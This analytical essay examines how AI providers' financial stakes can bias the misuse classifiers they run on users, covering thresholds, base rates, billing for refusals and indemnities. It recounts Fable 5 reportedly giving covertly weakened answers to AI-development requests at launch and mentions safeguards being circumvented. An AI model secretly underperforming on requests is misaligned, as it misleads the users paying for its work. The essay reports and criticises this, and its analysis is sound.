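# Conflicts of interest when AI providers classify their own users' intent

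## What misuse classifiers do and how money comes to depend on them

AI providers, the companies that run AI models and sell or give access to them, try to stop people from using those models to write malware, grow pathogens or commit fraud. There is too much traffic for staff to read, so providers rely on misuse classifiers, automated systems that score a request, a conversation or a whole account for signs of prohibited or harmful use. When the score passes a set threshold, the classifier flags the request or account as suspect. The user may then wait longer for an answer, get a weaker one or none at all, or lose the account. US communications law leaves companies a good deal of room to monitor their users in this way, as de Mello Barreto explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025).

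The company that runs the classifier also sends the bill, writes the contract and may face a lawsuit if someone gets hurt. Each of these can depend on what the company concluded about the user, so a provider often has a financial stake in how it judges its users.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a script that tries a few thousand passwords against "our login page", to check that the page locks the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Secure coding and debugging are benign. The "high-risk dual use" group includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), guessing passwords by brute force and bypassing a login, which security professionals and criminals both do every day. The developer's request fits partly in the benign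 group and partly in the high-risk dual use group.

At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks only whether the request is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it is, a slower model takes over. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes this second model as a "safety reasoner" that sorts the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. For some riskier uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If this classifier detects signs that harmful text is coming, the answer pauses on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either resumes or ends. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a similar two-step check. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, that check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the developer did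 not write could trigger it.

The provider chooses the threshold. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A request for a password-guessing script would very likely be blocked.

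If the score stays low, the developer gets the script. Otherwise, the outcome varies by company and model. Software that calls Claude directly receives a response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The developer can set up a fallback in advance so that a less capable model takes the refused request. Later requests in that conversation may then go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed a notice that extra safety checks were running and sometimes offered a retry on a faster, less capable model.

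So far, nobody has decided anything about the developer as a person. A notice of extra checks does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. That changes when flags accumulate on an account. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review. It may act against dual-use work when it sees "signs of malicious intent" or a pattern of escalation. It can then put the account on stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a vetted access programme, cut off the most advanced features, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool".

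How many users lose access over suspicious activity depends partly on how the customer has set things up. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers businesses that build on its models. If a business does not tag each of its users with an identifier, suspicious activity in its traffic can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access temporarily. If the business does tag them, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

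Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores customers on the frequency and severity of harmful content and on the "intentionality" of the behaviour. Repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards count as a sign of intent. An automated reviewer, which may be an AI model, then checks the finding, and a Microsoft employee may review it if the automated review's confidence is too low. If the finding stands, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension or termination without that chance. Anthropic issues warnings and bans accounts for repeated violations, and for business customers it ties the warnings to thresholds across the entire account.

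A provider that suspends a user for malicious intent goes further than a flag, because it records a judgement that the user meant to do something harmful or forbidden. This judgement is an intent label.

### Inferring intent

The text a classifier reads shows what a user asked for, but not necessarily why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch the code or someone planning to break into it. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since an attacker can type it too. For riskier security work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate work and misuse lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and neither fact is in the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also points out that skilled wrongdoers know how to make a dangerous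 task look like ordinary research.

Providers therefore look for evidence elsewhere, and the strongest they have is verified identity. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own team of authorised attackers must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Helton ran into Anthropic's block, registered for the programme and got approval for dual-use work a few days later.

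In one set of OpenAI's own tests, whether the model answered or refused depended mostly on what the company believed about the account. The tasks asked for a working demonstration that a software flaw can be exploited. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of them under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for vetted defenders.

A user's identity is limited evidence of their intent. A photo ID proves who someone is, but the provider relies largely on the applicant's word that a test is authorised. OpenAI also plans for the hijacking of trusted users' accounts.

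Account history is even weaker evidence of intent. Repeated flags can look like persistence, but a developer who spends a week on a login system will send similar requests all week, and if the classifier misreads one, it will probably misread the others. Ten such flags carry little more information than one. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, for example, a developer who posts as sergeykomlev reports receiving a "Cyber Abuse" warning about a day after using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build an ordinary feature for exporting customer records. The developer reports appealing with a full description of the project, but OpenAI let the warning stand without saying which request had caused it. This is only one user's account, but if it is accurate, the user had no way of knowing how to avoid a second warning.

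Providers can also act without deciding what a user intended. Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 over activity that looked close to bioweapons research, and it does not know whether they meant to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites the New York Times. Blocking on suspicion is easy to defend when a possible pathogen is involved, but it would be much harder to justify treating the same block, months later, as proof of what the users intended.

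### How often a flag is right

A false positive is a harmless request or user that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Even a classifier with low error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are malicious. (The figures here are invented, but the same calculation works with others.) A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, that adds 9,990 false flags. Of the 10,890 flags, only about 8% are correct. The developer with the login page is far more likely to be among the 9,990 wrongly flagged than the 900 correctly flagged.

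Changing the threshold or adding a second check moves these numbers a long way:

| Setting (per million requests, 1,000 malicious) | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| First setting, then a second check that upholds 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones | 810 | 999 | 45% |

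The lower threshold catches 90 more malicious requests and flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 444 for each additional malicious request caught. That may be a good trade if the harm is an epidemic and a false positive only slows an answer, but it is a bad one if each flag causes somebody to lose an account. The second check shows why providers run classifiers in series, but the 45% figure assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two models that both tend to flag harmless password scripts will do worse.

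Real systems show the same trade-off. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards active, on a set of biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

A classifier's error rate also depends on who defines an error. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the range it is meant to cover. In August 2026 it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it still deliberately sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model. If a vaccine researcher asks about a virus and gets the weaker model, Anthropic doesn't count a false positive, even though the classifier has flagged someone harmless. A low published error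 rate could therefore be accurate by Anthropic's definition but a poor guide to how often harmless people are flagged.

### Where the money comes in

Billing and misuse monitoring have drawn on the same records for years. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) observed that providers already logged each transaction to charge for it, and proposed those logs as a starting point for spotting misuse. They also warned that usage patterns would often only hint at misuse.

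A flag or an intent label can now affect a provider's finances in three ways. First, a suspended customer may stop paying, and Anthropic bills for some of the requests it refuses. Second, an indemnity, the provider's promise to bear a customer's legal costs and damages for certain claims, may exclude customers who misused the service. Third, a provider sued over an injury may argue that it owes less, or nothing, because the user broke the rules.

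This gives the provider a structural conflict of interest, meaning that it stands to gain or lose from its own decisions, whether or not that influences them. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has such a conflict but may still rule fairly. Showing that a provider is biased would require evidence that it moved a threshold or applied a label because of the money, or that its mistakes favour its own accounts more than a disinterested reviewer's would. Very little such evidence about AI providers is public.

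One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic's current documentation describes fallbacks as visible. The company plainly has a commercial interest in what this category covers. There is also a safety case for some restriction of this kind, since AI that speeds up AI research is a danger that OpenAI also tests for. The category alone does not show which reason decided a given refusal.

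Changes of threshold are just as hard to interpret. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after a report that researchers had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which wrongly flagged more routine coding, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The looser biology classifier followed in August. Anthropic gave plausible reasons of safety and usefulness for these changes. But the stricter classifier also helped put a product back on sale, and the looser one made that product more useful to paying customers.

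Providers can therefore have incentives to flag too much or too little. A provider benefits from finding misuse when it can bill for refusals, narrow its indemnities or blame the user in court. But customers who are repeatedly blocked may leave, and human review costs money. Javadi and colleagues noted that monitoring may also increase a provider's exposure to liability. Similarly, de Mello Barreto notes that if laws require companies to report only the misuse they discover, some may choose not to look for it.

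The provider's incentive can reverse over the life of one account. While a large customer is paying and nothing has gone wrong, the provider has reason to read an ambiguous request generously. Once someone has been hurt, it has reason to read the same request as proof that the user intended harm all along, unless an old flag would show that the provider knew and did nothing.

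## How a financial stake moves a classifier's decisions, in theory

How generously a provider reads an ambiguous request depends largely on where it sets its classifier's threshold. Decision theory has a standard formula for the best threshold, and adding a financial stake to that formula gives the direction and amount by which the stake moves it.

### The threshold without a stake

Let p be the probability that the user in a given session is malicious. Let F be the harm from flagging a harmless user, including lost work, annoyance and the time someone spends sorting it out. Let N be the harm from missing a malicious user. Assume for now that the provider treats all of this harm as its own, even when it falls on other people.

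If the provider flags the session, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pN, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + N)

With F = 20 and N = 180, the threshold is 20/200, or 0.10, so the provider should flag some people who are almost 90% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of the rule. In its example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the bank bears the loss if the payment turns out to be fraud.

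The same ratio applies when the costs are legal. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) estimates that in breast screening, a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care and a litigated missed cancer costs close to $1 million. If every missed cancer ended in a payment of that size, the formula would put the threshold near 0.12%. A very low threshold is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

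A cost-based threshold only works on real probabilities. Many classifiers produce scores that only rank requests from less to more suspicious, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a ranking is not enough for such a threshold.

### Adding a stake

Now suppose every flag earns the provider g, correct or not, as it would if the provider charged for refused requests that cost little to process. The provider's expected cost of flagging drops to (1 − p)F − g, and its threshold drops to (F − g)/(F + N). With g = 10, the threshold is 10/200, or 0.05.

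If every flag instead costs the provider k, perhaps because suspended customers stop paying, the threshold rises to (F + k)/(F + N). With k = 40, the threshold is 60/200, or 0.30.

Here is what each stake does to a batch of 1,000 similar sessions:

| Sessions | Cost of flagging all | Cost of flagging none | Provider's stake if it flags all | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.07, g = 10 | 930 × 20 = 18,600 | 70 × 180 = 12,600 | Gains 10,000 | Flags, at a net cost to itself of 8,600 |
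| p = 0.20, k = 40 | 800 × 20 = 16,000 | 200 × 180 = 36,000 | Loses 40,000 | Doesn't flag, because flagging would cost it 56,000 |

In the first batch, flagging does 6,000 more damage than leaving people alone, but the provider flags anyway. In the second, flagging would prevent 20,000 of damage, and the provider holds back. (The stake itself drops out of these totals, on the assumption that whatever the provider gains its customers lose, and the other way round.)

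A stake changes decisions only for sessions that fall between the right threshold and the tilted one. A session at p = 0.6 is flagged under all three thresholds, and one at p = 0.01 is flagged under none. The harm per session also never exceeds the stake. At p = 0.05, where the g = 10 provider is nearly indifferent, a flag does 10 more units of harm than it prevents. The total harm therefore depends on how many sessions fall between the two thresholds, which could be many in cybersecurity and biology, where ordinary work and misuse look alike.

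A large enough stake makes the provider's best decision the same for every user. If g is bigger than F, the threshold falls below zero and the provider does best by flagging everyone. If k is bigger than N, the threshold rises above 1 and the provider does best by flagging nobody. Elkan rules out both cases as unreasonable sets of costs, but a contract could create either.

The stake can also differ between customers. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs vary by record, each record gets its own threshold. If suspending one customer would cost the provider 40 and suspending another would cost 2, their thresholds are 0.30 and 0.11, so the provider could treat identical text from them differently.

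So far we have made the generous assumption that the provider counts everyone's costs as its own. If it bears only half of each, F is 10 and N is 90, and without a stake the threshold stays at 0.10. But now g = 10 lowers the threshold to zero, and k = 40 raises it to 0.50. The smaller the share of these costs a provider bears, the further a given stake moves its threshold. Bearing the costs unevenly can also move the threshold, even without a stake. For example, a provider that bears all of F but only a quarter of N has a threshold of 20/65, or about 0.31.

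### What a threshold reveals about motive

An outsider who learns that a provider flags at 0.05 can't tell from that threshold alone whether it reflects a stake of g = 10 or an honest belief that a missed attack costs 380 instead of 180, since 20/400 is also 0.05. The formula needs F, N, g and k as inputs, and nobody outside the company can measure them. For a rare catastrophe, nobody inside can measure N very well either. The formula shows which way a financial stake would push the threshold, but not whether the stake influenced anyone's decisions or whether the people who tune the classifier ever see the billing figures.

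Records of how a company made its choice are better evidence, and some exist for a related business, online advertising. Meta's automated systems score advertisers on Facebook and Instagram for signs of fraud. In 2025, Reuters reported from Meta's internal documents that the company banned an advertiser only when these systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. The articles are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In the formula, a threshold of 0.95 means that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is nineteen times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one.

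That reading is too simple, because Meta also had a milder option than a ban. It charged suspected fraudsters more to win its ad auctions, and a company with that option may reasonably ban advertisers only when it is nearly certain of fraud. The surcharge looks like a g, since advertisers pay more when Meta suspects them. However, Meta said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

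The budget is more informative than the threshold. According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Meta replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective picture. Even so, the budget is about as close as public evidence comes to a company stating its k.

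### Bias that leaves the threshold alone

A provider could publish its threshold, never change it, and still bias the results, for example by choosing which errors to fix. Engineers can't retrain away every mistake, so they have to prioritise. If wrong flags bring in money and missed misuse brings lawsuits, they will tend to address missed misuse first, and each choice will look sensible on its own. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands, who risked upsetting advertisers. Later, when Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser, it worked to make scam ads "not findable", according to Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

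How a provider defines an error matters just as much. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The others broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to Horwitz and Tham's articles. A classifier that missed all the others would have made no errors by Meta's definition. Similarly, Anthropic leaves harmless virology questions out of its count of false positives, so a classifier could block them without those blocks counting as errors.

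The probability can be wrong even when the threshold is right. Elkan shows how to correct a score when the share of malicious cases in real traffic differs from the share in the training data. If half the training examples are malicious but only one real request in a thousand is, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of about 0.9% after correction. A provider that skips this step will flag far too many people while truthfully reporting a threshold that sounds strict.

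A financial stake can also affect how a provider handles appeals and reports. Only people who have been flagged appeal, so appeals correct false positives but not false negatives. A provider that makes money from flags gains by understaffing appeals, because it spends less on wages and keeps what the wrong flags brought in. A provider that loses money on flags wants quick reviews, at least for accounts worth keeping. Misuse that a classifier misses comes to light through other people's reports, which a company can also neglect. In 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports a week that users filed about fraudsters messaging them. Meta was laying off staff around then, so cost-cutting may explain this as well as bias does.

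The timing of a provider's review may matter most. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and its mistakes are independent, a harmless user with 200 sessions has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that checks accounts continuously would probably dismiss a single flag among 200 sessions, but one that checks only after the user makes a claim has a good chance of finding a flag and a reason to emphasize it. Insurers have the same incentive, because they keep the money when they deny a valid claim.

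### When looking creates liability

A provider may also be better off financially if it doesn't check its users' intent at all. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, explains the reason using companies whose employees break the law. If a company is liable for any offence its employees commit, monitoring them lowers its expected fines by deterring some offences, but raises them because the authorities also learn about more of the offences that still happen.

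*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It will therefore choose not to monitor, although monitoring would prevent two offences. A bigger fine strengthens the incentive not to monitor, because the extra half fine grows with it.

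A company's own records can be used as evidence against it. In one cited example, the US government built its case against the securities firm Princeton Newport partly on the firm's documents and taped phone calls.

This perverse effect disappears if the company pays only when it failed to monitor properly. If the fine is twice the cost of proper monitoring, the company in the example saves money by monitoring. But a court then has to know what proper monitoring is, which is hard when every company needs something different. Arlen and Kraakman still think a badly specified duty is better than strict liability here, since it will produce some monitoring and strict liability may produce none. However, if liability depends only on that duty, a company that monitors well pays nothing for the offences that still happen. They therefore recommend combining the two approaches, with high penalties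 that fall if the company monitors and reports offences but stay large enough to make it bear the cost of the harm.

Users are not employees, and an AI provider is not automatically liable for what its users do. But if a flagged account can later be used to prove that the provider knew of a danger, every stored flag could add legal risk. The provider can reduce that risk by scoring less traffic, deleting scores sooner or never linking them to an account. Deterrence may also be weaker than in a workplace, because a banned user can often open another account. The provider would then face more of the added liability and get less of the benefit from classifying users.

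### Harmful customers who pay

The company Arlen describes wants its employees to behave, but an AI provider is in a more awkward position because the person causing harm may be a paying customer. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models this situation with a platform that charges businesses for access to its users and can spend money to find and block the harmful businesses.

In an example with invented numbers that fit the paper's equations, each interaction with a user is worth 10 to a harmful business and 8 to a safe one. The platform can't tell the businesses apart without an audit, so it charges both 8. Each interaction with the harmful business causes 30 of expected damage, which the business has no money to pay for. Society therefore has a net loss of 20, but a platform with no liability earns 8 and spends nothing on audits. If the law makes the platform pay for all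 the damage, it loses 22 on each of these interactions and starts blocking harmful businesses.

The platform blocks slightly too much, because blocking saves it 22 but saves the world only 20. The platform ignores the 2 that the harmful business was making. Hua and Spier conclude that when harmful businesses can pay little or nothing, the best level of liability is usually somewhat less than the full damage. If the platform sometimes blocks safe businesses by mistake, it loses their fees and so audits less, and the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without those mistakes.

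Meta's documents contain a calculation of this sort. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. On those figures, harmful customers were still profitable. Meta denies that its policy is to act only when forced.

Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue from such incentives that economics does not justify a broad legal shield for platforms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes shielding AI developers from tort claims over customers' misuse if a government-licensed private body certifies their safety practices. In Hua and Spier's terms, the shield removes the reason to block harmful customers, so a lot depends on whether the certifier requires monitoring, which Ball lists among the possible safeguards. If a developer owes damages for an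 accident but not for a customer's misuse, the shield also gives it a financial reason to label an incident as misuse, since the label would save it the whole sum in dispute.

### Lost customers, competition and reputation

Providers also lose money when wrongly flagged customers leave, and this loss counteracts g. In the first example, where each flag earned the provider 10, losing about 11 more for every harmless user it flags would bring the threshold back to 0.10. If only half of those users can leave, each departure would have to cost the provider about 22. Anthropic's loosening of its biology classifier in August 2026 is consistent with this, since blocked researchers can complain and try another model, though the company had other reasons too.

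Reputation also counteracts k. Meta's spokesman said that legitimate advertisers don't want scams on its platforms, which is surely true of most of them.

How well this discipline works depends on who bears the harm and what they can observe. Hua and Spier also study online shops, where buyers can refuse to deal with a seller. If buyers bear all the harm and can observe how hard the platform screens its sellers, a platform that screens badly earns less, so it will screen enough without any liability and may even screen too much. If buyers can't observe the screening, liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, similarly find that only liability gives a developer a reason to invest in its AI's factual accuracy, because users can't see how much it invests.

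Misuse classifiers generally meet neither condition. The victim of a phishing email is usually not a customer of the company whose model wrote it, and customers rarely know where the classifier's threshold is set.

Competition can push providers toward looser or stricter screening. When a cautious provider blocks a request, the user, whether a security researcher or a thief, may take it to a less strict one. This raises k for every provider. Hua and Spier find that competing platforms may screen too little, because they overlook part of the benefit to users, or too much when competition is fierce.

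Reputation restrains a provider only if people notice its lapses quickly. Arlen and Kraakman explain that reputation does little to make employees believe a company's promises to monitor them when outsiders can't tell how carefully the company checks or how many offences it finds. Users can easily notice a refused request and try it on a rival's model within a minute. An intent label is much harder to judge, because the user may never learn of it and can't compare it with the labels on other accounts.

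Reputation also restrains a provider less when both sides know that the relationship is about to end. A user who has lost an account, or who is suing over an injury, has no future business to withdraw. The provider still has a reputation to protect with other customers, but they will see little of the evidence, and by then its classification of the user's intent may determine who pays the damages.

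## What billing rules and contracts tie to a judgement about the user

A provider's judgement about a user can change what someone owes before anyone is hurt. The most direct example is that Anthropic charges customers for some of the requests its classifiers refuse.

### Paying for a refusal

The charge for a refused request to Claude Fable 5 depends on when the classifier stops the request and which category it falls into. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the input when the category is biology, frontier AI development, or distillation (training another model on Claude's output). It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or in a catch-all category for other harms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives two reasons for charging in the first three categories. Anthropic wants to disrupt coordinated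 attacks on its safeguards, and these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

The charge doesn't depend on any finding about intent. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who send the same refused request pay the same amount.

The first reason has some merit. Someone looking for a gap in a classifier can send thousands of versions of a forbidden request to see which ones get through, and if refusals are free, so is most of the search. But the charge is small. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives the model's launch price as $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 10,000 attempts of 500 tokens each would cost $50, which would hardly stop a criminal group. Anthropic can also discourage such searches without charging honest users, because refused requests now count against a customer's rate limit, the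 cap on how much the customer can send in a given time. In June, refusals that came before any output did not count.

The second reason explains why cybersecurity is exempt, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic is simply after revenue. A company that wanted to make money from refusals would probably start with cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, hit a safety refusal.

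It is less clear what a low rate means here, because Anthropic's help page refers to false-positive rates while its *Claude Platform release notes* refer to "low volumes of false positives", which is a different measure. If a category produces 100 refusals a day and 60 of them are mistakes, the volume is low, but most of the people charged did nothing wrong. Anthropic warns in its documentation that beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology category, so an honest researcher may have to pay for a refused request.

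Anthropic has changed the rule twice. Until 2 June 2026 it billed for refusals on its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, even when the model had produced nothing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, it stopped that day, a week before it launched Fable 5. On launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the new rule covered all of Anthropic's production models and would spare customers the token costs of most fallbacks. On 24 September Anthropic announced that it was "resuming billing" in the three categories, on every platform.

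In biology, the order of events fits Anthropic's explanation. At launch, Anthropic expected many false positives and didn't charge for refusals that came before any output. It loosened the classifier on 6 August and began charging for these refusals seven weeks later. Anthropic also says the list of billed categories may change as it keeps measuring errors. That policy is sensible, but it gives the company a reason to undercount errors, since a category with too many acknowledged mistakes should become free again.

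If the classifier fires after the model has started writing, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial answer in every category, as it did in June. A cybersecurity request can therefore be free or not depending on whether the classifier fires before or after the model starts writing. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer. If they asked for the answer all at once and a fallback model takes over, they are charged for the partial text without seeing it.

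The customer pays separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's lower price. In June, Anthropic told developers that they would pay only for the model that answered, unless the first model had already produced output. They now pay for both models in the billed categories.

Anthropic reduces the cost of retrying a long conversation on a different model. Claude can cache text it has already processed and reread it for a tenth of the usual price. A different model can't use that cache, so Anthropic credits the customer for the cost of building a new one. According to AWS, developers who handle the retry themselves on Amazon's cloud must claim the credit within five minutes and resend the same request.

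### Whether refusals make money

Anthropic's prices allow an estimate of how much revenue a flag brings in. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the Opus models that take over cost half as much. The table assumes a 4,000-token answer and no caching.

| What happens | Customer pays, 200,000 tokens of input | Customer pays, 2,000 tokens of input |
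|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers | $2.20 | $0.22 |
| Free refusal, then Opus answers | $1.10 | $0.11 |
| Billed refusal, then Opus answers | $3.10 | $0.13 |

For the short request, a flag costs Anthropic revenue whether or not the company bills for the refusal. For the long one, such as a request to read a stack of papers, a billed refusal brings in 90 cents more than an answer from Fable 5 would have. The break-even point is an input five times as long as the output, or about fifty times if the input is already cached.

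The 90-cent gain usually doesn't last. After a fallback, later messages in the conversation normally go to the cheaper model, and Anthropic takes in $1.10 less on each long one, so one more message of that size more than cancels the gain. The 90 cents is also only revenue, and Anthropic may have the added cost of processing the same text with two models.

So the provider's gain from a flag, g in the threshold formula, is small here and often negative. But the September change made wrong flags cheaper for Anthropic, by $2.00 each in the long example, so it has less financial reason to fix them. The customer who fares worst is a developer who has set up no fallback and keeps rewording a biology request, because they pay for every refusal and get nothing.

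### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

One of the billed categories, frontier AI development, covers the requests to which Fable 5 gave secretly weakened answers at launch.

Anthropic had disclosed this in general terms in the 319-page safety report that came with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations as it ran, and retraining a small part of the model. The targets included systems for the first stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

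A developer could easily have missed this. The billing guide by Bricken and colleagues listed blocks for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for AI development. Since there was no refusal or fallback, an affected customer would presumably have paid Fable 5's full price for a worse answer.

Anthropic argued on safety grounds that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It had made the same argument earlier, in a February risk report. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

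None of that explains the secrecy. Anthropic gave a separate reason for it, in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building it takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and would let it launch quickly with very few false positives. That may be true, but users who don't know about a restriction can't report being restricted by mistake, so Anthropic lost the most obvious way to check its claim.

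Critics thought the motive was commercial. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". In the same article, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. This would still advance the frontier, he argued, and would widen Anthropic's lead.

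Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, made the most specific case in Interconnects. Anthropic openly sent biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and Lambert asked why it couldn't do the same for AI research. He called the hidden version part of a set of "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Anthropic's statement about probing partly answers his question, though the company had launched visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity that flagged a lot of harmless work. It could have done the same for AI research, but that would have annoyed more AI developers.

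Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. It apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 or return a reason for the refusal, but it kept the restriction. A spokesperson defended the restriction partly by citing the ban on building competing models, which the company called standard in the industry, and partly on national security grounds. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, which gave it an interest in protecting its lead but also a reason to avoid a scandal.

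The opening chapter of the revised safety report explains the restriction entirely in terms of safety and the terms of service, but a later heading calls the original version "our competitive use safeguards". This could be an admission of a competitive motive or just shorthand for the clause about competing models, and the heading alone isn't enough to tell which.

A commercial motive wouldn't necessarily make the restriction improper. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the safety report, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors, even for partly competitive reasons, and that the serious mistake was hiding the limits. That seems right as far as the customer's bill is concerned, because a customer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend weeks on a bad design instead of buying help elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal.

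Anthropic admitted that it had covertly given some customers less than they asked for in an area where it had a commercial interest. The episode is therefore unusually good evidence of what the company did, but much weaker evidence of why. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to hold back the same customers, and both still apply after the reversal. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged those customers for requests it refuses.

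### Indemnities and what the customer should have known

Businesses worry that a model's output will infringe copyright, so providers promise to defend them against such claims and pay the damages. The promises have exclusions, some of which depend on what the customer knew or did. Providers revise these terms often. The table summarises the standard business terms as of 2025.

| Provider | Exclusion based on knowledge | Exclusion based on safety features |
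|---|---|---|
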